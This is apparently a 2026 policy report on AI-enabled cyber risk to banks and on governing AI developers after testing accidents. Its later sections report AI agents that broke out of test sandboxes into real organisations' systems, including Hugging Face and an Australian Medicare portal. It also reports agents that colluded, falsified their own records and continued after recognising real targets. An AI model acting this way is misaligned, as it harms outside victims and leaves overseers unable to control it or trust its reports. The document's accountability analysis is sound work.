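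The proposals would also make the National Cyber Security Centre's assessment framework a key benchmark for supervisors. They would not cover British branches of foreign firms. The guidance would create no new rules, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026) reports that the PRA will give cyber and operational resilience "materially greater weight" in its supervision. The regulators expect some firms to find gaps they will have to fix.

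### What is known about the plans sent to the ECB

The ECB promised to compare the banks' plans, identify common weaknesses and share its conclusions with the banks. It did not promise to publish them. Press reports on its annual review of banks, published on 19 November, included no findings from the plans.

The review shows why the ECB asked for them. Of the 108 banks it covered, 92% (about 99) had deficiencies in areas such as cybersecurity, supplier management and technology controls (Bentzien, 2026, *EZB*). Nearly three-quarters received poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). The 92% figure does not separate minor deficiencies, such as a missing document, from serious security gaps, so the scores are probably better evidence that many of the problems are serious.

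Of the new measures the ECB imposed on 78 banks in 2026, only 12% concerned operational risk, which includes technology failures and cyberattacks, while 33% concerned credit risk, according to trend's *EZB*. This looks like a mild response to such widespread weaknesses. It may partly reflect a decision to have banks fix known problems before the ECB orders further changes, since Buch's letter told them to deal with outstanding findings without delay.

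The ECB has made operational resilience one of its two priorities for 2027–29, according to newmoney's *Τα 6 μέτωπα που ανοίγει ο SSM*, so its supervisors will have time to check whether banks do what they promised. They should start with the deadlines in the banks' plans, such as a promise to replace an unsupported system by June, because each is either met or missed. The ECB could publish the share of deadlines met without telling attackers which banks are behind.

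## When one flaw threatens the whole financial system

A bank can meet every commitment to its supervisor and still be unable to make payments because the other banks, or a supplier they all depend on, have stopped working. Supervisors cannot prevent this kind of failure by inspecting banks one at a time.

An incident is systemic if it stops the financial system from doing something the economy needs, such as paying wages or settling trades. The October attacks hit 16 South Korean financial firms but were not systemic. The intruder took data and apparently stayed out of the banks' core networks, so customers could presumably go on paying their bills. A single failure is systemic if it hits the system through which all banks pay one another, because no other firm can take over that work.

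Separate attacks can also combine to threaten the financial system. The ESRB points out that financial stability has relied on attacks rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping. Cheap, automated attacks make both conditions less likely to hold.

### From a software flaw to a run on a bank

Suppose 20 banks send payments through the same supplier's software. One morning an attacker exploits a flaw in it, and the supplier shuts down the service to stop the intrusion. Bank A uses different software and has not been attacked. It has €200 million in its account at the central bank, expects €900 million from the 20 banks that day and has to pay out €1 billion. The €900 million doesn't arrive, so Bank A is €800 million short by the evening, although it is profitable and its loans are sound.

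If Bank A delays its payments, the banks waiting for them run short of cash too. Lenders can't easily tell a bank with a supplier outage from a bank with real losses, and may stop lending to both. Customers whose cards have failed move their savings elsewhere as soon as they can. Banks that need cash quickly sell bonds, which lowers the value of the same bonds held by other banks.

Several of these steps have happened, though not all in one incident. In November 2023, ransomware at the New York brokerage of ICBC, China's largest bank, disrupted its settlement of trades in US government bonds. The brokerage temporarily owed another bank, BNY Mellon, $9 billion, and ICBC had to supply the money. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, in a bank run that involved no cyberattack.

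The International Monetary Fund (IMF) note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) cites two outages whose effects spread to core markets. One hit Britain's main system for large payments in 2023, and the other hit its euro-area counterpart in February 2025. Technical faults caused both outages, and both systems recovered. These cases are good evidence that a technical failure can hold up payments and leave a firm short of cash. A cyberattack could plausibly set off a general loss of confidence, but that claim rests on reasoning from other kinds of crisis.

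Damaged data would make such a crisis harder to manage, as the chair of the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that handles failing banks, explained in an October speech, *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* (FSB). If a bank is losing deposits after an attack and its records are unreliable, officials can't be sure how much cash it has left. The bank may weaken while they wait for better figures, but if they act at once they may close a bank that could have survived.

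### Why a shared supplier matters

Suppose each of 20 banks has a 2% chance of a serious failure in any month, and the failures are independent. The chance that exactly *k* banks fail in the same month is C(20, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(20−*k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* banks out of 20. Summing over *k* from 5 to 20 gives about a 0.004% chance that five or more banks fail in the same month. If one supplier serves all 20 and has the same 2% chance of failing, that chance is 2%, about 500 times as high.

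| Arrangement | Chance that five or more banks fail in a month | Average time between such months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 independent banks, 2% each | 0.004% | About 2,200 years |
| 20 independent banks, 4% each | 0.1% | About 87 years |
| One supplier for all, 2% | 2% | About 4 years |
| One supplier for all, 0.2% | 0.2% | About 42 years |
| Two suppliers with ten banks each, 2% each | 4% | About 2 years |

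The first and third rows both average 0.4 failures a month, so sharing a supplier doesn't add failures here. But it makes them all happen on the same day, when no bank can help another.

Separate attacks also matter, as the second row shows. If AI only doubled each bank's own risk, months with five or more failures would be about 25 times as frequent.

A large cloud company may be much better at security than a small bank, but even a supplier ten times as reliable as the banks (fourth row) would cause far more joint failures than independent banks would. Splitting the banks between two suppliers makes a failure of ten banks more frequent but cuts the chance that all 20 fail from 2% to 0.04%. This may be worthwhile if the remaining ten can keep essential payments going, but it may be useless if both suppliers depend on the same vulnerable library. DORA requires financial firms in the EU to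 keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB warns that the register may miss such dependencies further down the supply chain.

Real banks fall somewhere between independence and complete dependence. About a fifth of major incidents at banks between January 2025 and September 2026 originated with outside suppliers, according to Portfolio.hu's *Az EKB szerint az AI felgyorsítja a kibertámadásokat* (2026), which summarises an ECB study, *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026). The figure counts all kinds of incident, not just attacks, and does not show how many banks each one affected. On 20 October, a Google Cloud failure in London disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at Revolut, a financial app, as well as services at several other firms. The failure lasted hours and would have been far more serious if it had lasted a week.

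Encryption is shared even more widely. PYMNTS's *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks* (2026) reports that the Bank of England has told firms to find out where they use encryption, in case AI weakens current methods. If one widely used supplier is slow to replace its encryption, many firms will be exposed at once.

### Four analyses of the danger

The IMF published its analysis in June and the ESRB in July. Aldasoro and colleagues wrote theirs at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, though the views are their own. The fourth source is a letter to the G20 finance ministers and central bank governors from Andrew Bailey, who runs the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB, which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, summarised the letter in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance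 Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026).

| Analysis | Evidence | Main judgement |
|---|---|---|
| ESRB | AISI's tests of AI models; three invented scenarios | Systemic risk has risen, and no existing framework fully contains it |
| IMF | Other organisations' figures on attacks; past payment outages | The danger comes from the scale of attacks, not new kinds of attack |
| BIS | Attack costs, counts of flaws and fixes, share prices | The effect depends on access, computing power and incentives |
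| FSB | None in its published summaries | AI could undermine confidence across the whole market |

None of these figures is the probability of a financial crisis. Aldasoro and colleagues took the most measurements, but mostly of what comes before a crisis. They estimate that a full attack with other leading models costs about a fifth as much as one with Mythos Preview, but these estimates are for a single attempt. They don't cover how often an attempt succeeds or whether a successful one would stop payments.

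Their share-price evidence is weaker still. Shares in cybersecurity companies fell sharply after the Mythos announcement, even after allowing for movements in technology shares generally. Many people interpreted this as a sign that AI would make existing security products obsolete. Aldasoro and colleagues add that banks may need fewer such products because AI strengthens their own defences. Both explanations concern the companies' future sales more than financial stability.

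The ESRB supports its case with results from The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. It says the latest models can complete every step, while models from late 2025 completed 34% on average. This exaggerates the jump because it compares the latest models' best attempts with the older models' average, and the early version of Mythos Preview failed to finish in most of its attempts.

The ESRB's three scenarios better show how trouble might spread. In the first, criminals use AI to steal from small banks, other financial firms and crypto companies. Authorities have to step in at one failing bank, several crypto companies go bankrupt, and customers move their deposits to bigger banks, but the wider financial system keeps functioning.

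In the second scenario, foreign intelligence services establish themselves inside most large EU banks and financial authorities within three months. Payments continue as normal, but foreign competitors gain a lasting advantage from stolen information.

Only the third scenario is a full systemic crisis. A hostile state attacks payment and settlement systems at the same time and spreads false information to frighten the public. It also leaks its AI model so that criminals join in. The backup arrangements cannot absorb the attack, but this is an assumption of the scenario, not a test result. The ESRB does not estimate how likely any of the three scenarios is.

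Part of the first scenario is already out of date. The ESRB, which stopped collecting data on 1 June, imagined criminals being offered limited models on the dark web, but since late August they have been able to download GLM-5.3 for free. Large thefts have happened too. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that the crypto exchange Binance lost $6.3 billion in October and that the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa said hackers stole around €100 million. It is unclear what AI contributed to either theft, and neither set off a wider crisis.

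The analyses agree about shared suppliers but differ on how far the advantage has shifted to attackers. The ESRB expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term, while Aldasoro and colleagues say only that costs may favour attackers. Adrian and colleagues think many existing defences remain useful if banks expand them, but don't rule out a more fundamental overhaul later.

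They also differ on where to act first. FSB (2026) reports that Bailey called on governments to support the safe release of AI models "as a priority". Adrian and colleagues argue that governments cannot rely on keeping models contained. Later events support their argument. GLM-5.3 became available for download around 28 August, the date that Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* gives for Bailey's letter. Controlling releases can still delay the next generation of models, but banks have to prepare for attackers who already have the current one.

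The ESRB worries most about Europe's dependence on foreign models, whereas the IMF note gives more space to poorer countries. Banks there run the same global software with fewer staff to patch it. They also rely more on small suppliers of custom software, who may be slow to issue patches. AI may be less effective against unusual software, which would be a partial advantage.

### Supervising the suppliers

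DORA lets EU financial regulators designate a technology company as critical and oversee it directly. CNA reports that they named 19 companies last year, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The regulators can demand information, inspect the company, recommend changes and fine it for withholding information, but they cannot simply order it to install a patch. As a last resort, national supervisors can tell banks to stop using the company, but this threat is hard to carry out because a bank that runs on the company's cloud might need years to leave.

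Britain has had a similar regime since January 2025, under which the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical. US banking regulators can examine companies that provide certain services to banks.

Google Cloud failed in October and Microsoft had a 24-hour outage in November, although both were on the EU's list of supervised suppliers. Banks therefore need a plan for losing a supervised supplier. These recent outages are only limited evidence about whether oversight works, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

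Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future. Designation would make most sense once banks rely on a model for something they cannot stop doing, such as approving payments or watching for intruders.

### Testing more than one bank at a time

Adrian and colleagues recommend exercises that combine a technical failure with its financial effects. Exercises usually test the two separately. In 2024, the ECB tested how 109 banks would recover from a cyberattack on their core databases, but it tested each bank separately, so the results could not show how one bank's missing payments would affect other banks. Quantum Dawn VII, an industry exercise in 2023, rehearsed the loss of a critical supplier.

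Debater.gr's *ESRB* reports that the adverse scenario for the next EU-wide bank stress test should be ready in mid-January 2027, but does not describe this as a cyber test. A combined cyber and financial test could remove one shared supplier for three days and calculate each bank's cash every hour. If a bank ran short and delayed its payments, the test would deduct them from the cash of the banks expecting them. This would show that Bank A in the example is at risk, even though it looks safe in a test of its own computers.

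### Keeping essential payments going

If a backup route can carry only a tenth of normal payments, somebody has to choose which payments go through. Wages, benefits and payments that other banks need by the evening should probably come before share purchases. Banks and authorities need to agree on the order in advance, because otherwise each bank will put its own customers first.

Britain has part of such an agreement. In its 2022 cyber stress test, the Bank of England used the end of the day a payment is due as the deadline for restoring critical payments. The deadline is clear, but it does not cover which payments to drop.

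Both the euro area and Britain have contingency arrangements for their main payment systems. These help if the main system's hardware fails, but much less if the backup runs the same vulnerable software or if an attacker has altered the payment instructions before they reach either system. CeFPro Connect reports that financial institutions are being urged to consider "bare-metal" backups, which are machines disconnected from the network that let engineers rebuild a service from scratch. US banks have a voluntary scheme, Sheltered Harbor, for keeping a protected copy of customers' account data. A copy of the balances would let a bank pay out basic sums while engineers repaired its other systems.

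### Lending to a bank that is cut off

Bank A needs to borrow €800 million, perhaps only overnight, and the central bank exists partly to make such loans. It lends against collateral, usually bonds, which it values below their market price for safety. With a 10% reduction, Bank A would have to hand over bonds with a market value of about €889 million.

The loan also depends on computers, because Bank A has to transfer the bonds and the central bank has to receive them and credit the account. Silicon Valley Bank had trouble moving collateral to the Federal Reserve in time even though its systems were working. Adrian and colleagues therefore want central banks' continuity plans to cover lending during a cyber crisis. In a useful test, banks would pledge bonds and receive money with the normal connection switched off.

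Failing banks are a harder case. According to the October speech, an FSB review found only four of 19 jurisdictions fully compliant with the international standard on funding a bank while authorities resolve it. The EU's banking union did not fully comply. The review did not test funding arrangements under attack, so readiness for a cyber crisis could be worse than these findings suggest.

### Disconnecting a bank and letting it back in

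Daniele Tonella, the Dutch bank ING's technology chief, said that ING turns systems off "at the first smell" of a problem because it considers an intrusion worse than losing a service for a few hours. The French bank BRED also shut down its website and app after an attack on 1 December and gradually restored them on 3 December, according to a consultant's account in Khaleej Times' *AI cyberattacks threaten global banking networks with unprecedented fraud* (2026).

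This rule is sensible for one bank. But if 20 banks suspect the same problem on the same morning and all disconnect from the payment system, they halt payments themselves, whether or not an attacker has reached them. A system-wide rule should therefore let a bank close its app on its own authority but require it to call the payment system's operator before it stops paying other banks.

Banks also need a rule for reconnecting. If 20 banks all accept one independent check of each bank, they need 20 checks, compared with 380 if each bank demands its own proof that the other 19 are clean. The check could require rebuilt machines, new passwords and a few hours of small payments before the bank returns to normal volumes. The ING and BRED cases each involve a single bank's own services, so they provide little evidence about how 20 banks would reconnect at once.

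### Contacts across borders

A failure in one London data centre can affect customers in several countries, and each country's supervisor will want to know whether an attack caused it. In 2024, European supervisors announced a framework for coordinating their response to a systemic cyber incident, and the G7 rehearsed a large cross-border cyberattack. Both came before models like Mythos Preview, so the planners may have assumed that officials would have more time to respond.

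The simplest improvement is a printed list of people who can make decisions at night, with their phone numbers, and a way to confirm a caller's identity that does not depend on the attacked network. Confirmation matters because AI can imitate a voice, and a false order to disconnect a bank could do as much damage as an intrusion.

### The call for rough answers

On 3 December, the trade publication Risk.net reported a call for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies (Clancy, 2026, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*). The same day, the ESRB published the conclusions of its November meeting, in which it now ranks cyber risk as the greatest systemic threat to the EU's financial system, according to newmoney's *ESRB*. The ranking is a judgement, but it strengthens the case for acting before better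 measurements exist.

Some of the measures above could start in rough form. Banks could agree on a first list of essential payments within weeks, and supervisors could ask each bank to name the ten outside products it could not operate without for a day. The answers would be incomplete, but comparing them would reveal the most obvious shared suppliers. Rules for disconnecting need more care, because a bad rule could spread the disruption it was meant to contain.

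Patching by large technology companies is harder to improve quickly. Denis Beau of the Bank of France suggested that regulators could eventually set deadlines for installing security patches. The ESRB warns that faster patching will interrupt services more often. Any deadline would therefore have to leave time for staged releases to avoid causing another outage like CrowdStrike's.

The DORA overseers could start by asking the 19 designated companies for the same figures on exposure and failed emergency patches that supervisors could collect from banks. They already have the power to demand this information. One such figure from a supplier that serves 20 banks would reveal a risk that inspections of those banks might miss.

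## Accidents during testing, incident reporting and outside audit

Restricting who may use a model does not prevent accidents during the developer's own tests. In the accidents that came to light in 2026, a developer gave an AI agent a simulated or harmless task, and the agent broke into a real organisation's computers while trying to complete it. No outsider was involved, unlike in cases of misuse, where an outsider uses a model for crime or spying, as the attacker on the Korean banks apparently did.

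Developers run many cyber tests with safeguards off, so the least restricted version of a model may be running inside the company months before any vetted bank or hospital can use it. If it attacks someone, the developer may hold the only records of what happened. The victim then depends on the developer to look for the accident and report it.

### Who noticed, and how long the victims waited

| Incident | Unauthorised access | Who noticed | Victim told | Public told |
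|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI found the link to its agents on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Three organisations that Anthropic's models breached | From April | Anthropic, on 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Medicare statistics portal in Australia | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | Late September |

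Only Hugging Face noticed its intruder without the developer's help. OpenAI's agents had searched Hugging Face's systems for clues to help them pass a cyber test. OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had several earlier chances to stop them. Around 26 May, an internal team saw forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to a cyber test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They rebuilt the service and the tests resumed on 7 July, but agents regained internet access within a day.

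Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice and act on warning signs. The failure to act seems more important. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but staff received real alerts in June and July and the tests continued. An alert helps only if somebody has the authority, and preferably the duty, to stop the test.

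Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI now requires staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 past test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. One model mistook real companies' systems for part of the exercise and continued even after recognising that they were real. A newer model stopped when it realised the systems were real.

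The earliest of these incidents dates from April, so it went unnoticed for roughly three months. Anthropic notified the three organisations three days after identifying the incidents and at first could reach only two of them, neither of which had detected anything. This suggests that a count based on victims' reports would miss many accidents.

The Medicare case was much slower. An OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards had been asked to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

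OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August but waited at least 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It then emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber officials learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent, about three months after the breach happened. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but Services Australia also needed a faster way to pass on a warning.

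Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

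OpenAI responded better in at least one later case. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company told the state of New South Wales about that intrusion within 48 hours. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no similar breach of Australian government sites.

By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day to review old records. The number of organisations notified gives little indication of how serious the incidents were.

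### Who investigated

OpenAI led the investigation into the Hugging Face attack and hired CrowdStrike to check important findings. It also invited in METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

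They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also falsified small parts of their own records in about 7% of the cases METR evaluated. This falsification is a serious problem for any investigation that relies on such records, and it shows why outsiders need the raw data, which OpenAI provided for more than a thousand agents.

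OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could remove any non-public information from the published report except the basic terms of the engagement. METR says the removals hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes them. More importantly, OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were out of scope, so METR could explain why the agents attacked but had no mandate to establish why people let the tests continue after the alerts.

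METR also acknowledges that, while editing its report, it considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its conclusions, and there is no reason to think it hid anything. Still, an investigator who depends on companies for future invitations is in a weaker position than one with a legal right of access.

The Australian government set up a task force. At a senator's request, ministers released almost 100 pages of emails and messages, which revealed the nine-day delay inside the government. Parliament got a more detailed account of the government's conduct than anything METR could publish about OpenAI's handling of its alerts.

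### What the law would have required in the Medicare case

The main reporting laws set different deadlines, but they share the weakness of being written mainly for catastrophes. The fourth column below assumes the deadline ran from 12 August, the latest date by which OpenAI had documented the breach.

| Law | Who gets the report | Deadline | Date in this case | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
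| EU AI Act and its code of practice | European AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | Doubtful |
| California's frontier AI law | State emergency office | 15 days | 27 August | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act | State government | 72 hours | 15 August | No; in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois audit requirement | No incident report from the audit itself | Annual audit | None | No; audits begin in 2028 |

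The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code that helps them comply adds the five-day limit, and shortens it to two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The Act defines serious incidents as those involving deaths, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure or violations of fundamental rights. Reading non-public statistics would be hard to fit into that definition. The model was also unreleased and the victim was outside the EU, so the developer might not have had to report the incident to the AI Office.

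California's law, which has applied since January 2026, covers a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing public suggests that the Medicare agent came close to causing a critical safety incident. The Hugging Face case is more arguable because agents falsified records, but a lawyer could dispute whether this materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

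The companies have room to interpret the California and EU laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it meets those laws, applies to models it has released but only in some cases to those it uses internally, and all three accidents happened during internal work.

New York's law largely follows California's definitions, so its shorter reporting deadline would probably not have helped even if the law had already been in force. A developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million in California and, for repeat violations, up to $3 million in New York. Illinois's annual audits could reveal that a company ignores its alerts, if auditors are allowed to examine them, but an audit months later does not replace promptly notifying the victim.

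So OpenAI could probably have kept quiet about Medicare without breaking any of these four laws. Even where they apply, they require the company to report to a regulator in Brussels or an American state, which might not tell the Australian government. Ordinary data-breach laws don't fill the gap, because they usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, and it can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

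A better rule would require the developer to tell the victim, and the cyber agency in the victim's country, within 72 hours of having good reason to suspect unauthorised access. The rule would apply regardless of the amount of harm, which the developer often cannot judge from outside. In the Medicare case, Services Australia would have received a warning by 15 August, 26 days before the email arrived.

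Such a rule would produce many reports of trivial intrusions, and some early reports would be wrong. Developers might also worry that victims would sue them. A short private notice would limit these problems, since the developer would only have to identify the affected system, list what is still unknown and name a contact. Agencies could set a higher threshold for telling the public.

A reporting deadline that starts on discovery also doesn't make companies discover incidents sooner. Fifty-four days passed between the Medicare breach and 12 August. The deadline would never begin for a company that never searches its records, so the law would have to require developers to keep those records and monitor tests as they happen. Australia is considering mandatory reporting and plans an AI safety law for 2027. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would welcome a reporting duty.

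### Pauses, and who can tell whether they happened

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August while it strengthened its test systems, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. On 20 September, an agent in training got past the network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

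The September incident is evidence against the new barriers but for the new monitoring. OpenAI noticed and responded far faster than it had in the summer. Anthropic also stopped its cyber tests on 23 July, the same day its review found signs of trouble. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds that the company temporarily halted training.

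OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was easier to verify than either of its training pauses, because outsiders can see whether a company releases a product but not whether its computers are idle. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, tests had found that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. Holding back a finished model is costly, which makes the decision more convincing than a statement of principle. But no rule required OpenAI to withhold the model, and none would stop the company from resuming training too early.

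### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could check such claims. In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes Apollo's terms. A team of six will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms are better than METR's in August, at least on paper.

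The terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI still fall short of what Altman promised, as the newsletter argues. Evaluators get access according to what each assessment needs, and Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can at least say so. The public would then know something was missing, but the agreement as described gives nobody the power to order its disclosure.

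OpenAI presents these arrangements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which President Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and sets no legal penalty for companies that break it.

The accord gives a company considerable freedom to choose its auditor and decide what the auditor examines. Apollo's study of whether models behave deceptively is valuable, but it might not reveal that staff had taken a month to warn a hospital. An audit should sample past alerts and check when each one reached someone who could stop the test.

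Public promises may carry some legal weight in the United States, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The FTC can demand internal documents, which METR could not. But it may have trouble acting on an accident that harmed another company rather than consumers, unless the developer had misled its customers about safety.

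### Safety cases before large training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Safety-critical industries such as nuclear power have long used safety cases. The developer makes a claim, such as "no agent in this test can reach the internet", and must support it with evidence, such as repeated failed attempts to break out. An inspector can then challenge the weakest part of the argument.

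On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce safety cases before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than an aircraft.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a procedure in which someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case for a training run, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. Auditors get enough access to check the case, and the company tells affected outsiders as soon as possible after an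 accident.

If OpenAI had followed these rules in June, the alert of 27 June would probably have led to more than a decision by the people on call. But the guidelines have a large gap. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only this kind of training, not how employees or customers use a model. It is also unclear whether a stand-alone cyber test, like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, would need its own case.

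OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). An internal advisory group may review its safety decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Both are closer to the company than an outside regulator would be. If OpenAI trained a model without an adequate safety case, it would be up to these bodies or an employee to object, and the guidelines set no external penalty.

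A company that does this alone may also fall behind a less careful competitor. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports another proposal, made around the start of December, to require all developers to show that their safeguards work before going beyond agreed capability levels. The proposal does not specify where the first level should be or how a developer would pass the check.

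### A licensing or inspection body

A licensing body would decide whether a developer may train or release a model. An inspection body would leave that decision to the developer but could enter its offices, demand records and question staff. The accidents of 2026 support inspection more than licensing, because the unanswered questions are mostly factual, such as who saw an alert and why the test continued.

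One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* suggested the US National Transportation Safety Board as a model, since it investigates air crashes and publishes the causes but does not fine airlines. The commenter wanted investigations of AI accidents above a set severity to be compulsory if companies would not accept them voluntarily. METR also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers disobeyed users, escaped tests or faked results. An investigator who saw all of these incidents could find patterns that no single company can see.

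Some of the pressure for legal duties comes from the industry. Lehane (2026) says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Some of these rules could still be unfair to smaller competitors.

Licensing has more serious problems. One is the lack of published standards, which critics of the US review already complain about. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer, argued in June that not even officials knew what a developer had to do to get permission. Without a standard, officials have good reason to refuse, since they would be blamed for a dangerous release but not for a delayed one. The essay also pointed to a shortage of officials with experience of frontier AI, and a licence would mean little if the people granting it could not judge a safety case.

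Rules may also miss the underlying problem. David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who helped write its preparedness framework, blames a culture of rushing from one launch to the next. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports his view that AI companies should run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one human error does not cause a disaster. He thinks this requires more than new laws. But nuclear plants and airports also have inspectors, and a manager who expects an inspection is more likely to stop a test after a worrying alert.

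An inspectorate would need some of the same scarce experts as a licensing body, and spies would want the records it collected. But it could start by investigating only a few serious accidents a year and publishing the causes. It would only have to decide whether a company had done what it said it would, not whether a model is safe enough.

Australian inspectors' powers would end at the border, so they could not enter a data centre in the United States to find out how an agent reached Medicare. They would have to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. To change this, Australia could make cooperation with investigations a condition of selling AI services to its government, or agree with the United States that each country's inspectors will investigate on the other's behalf.
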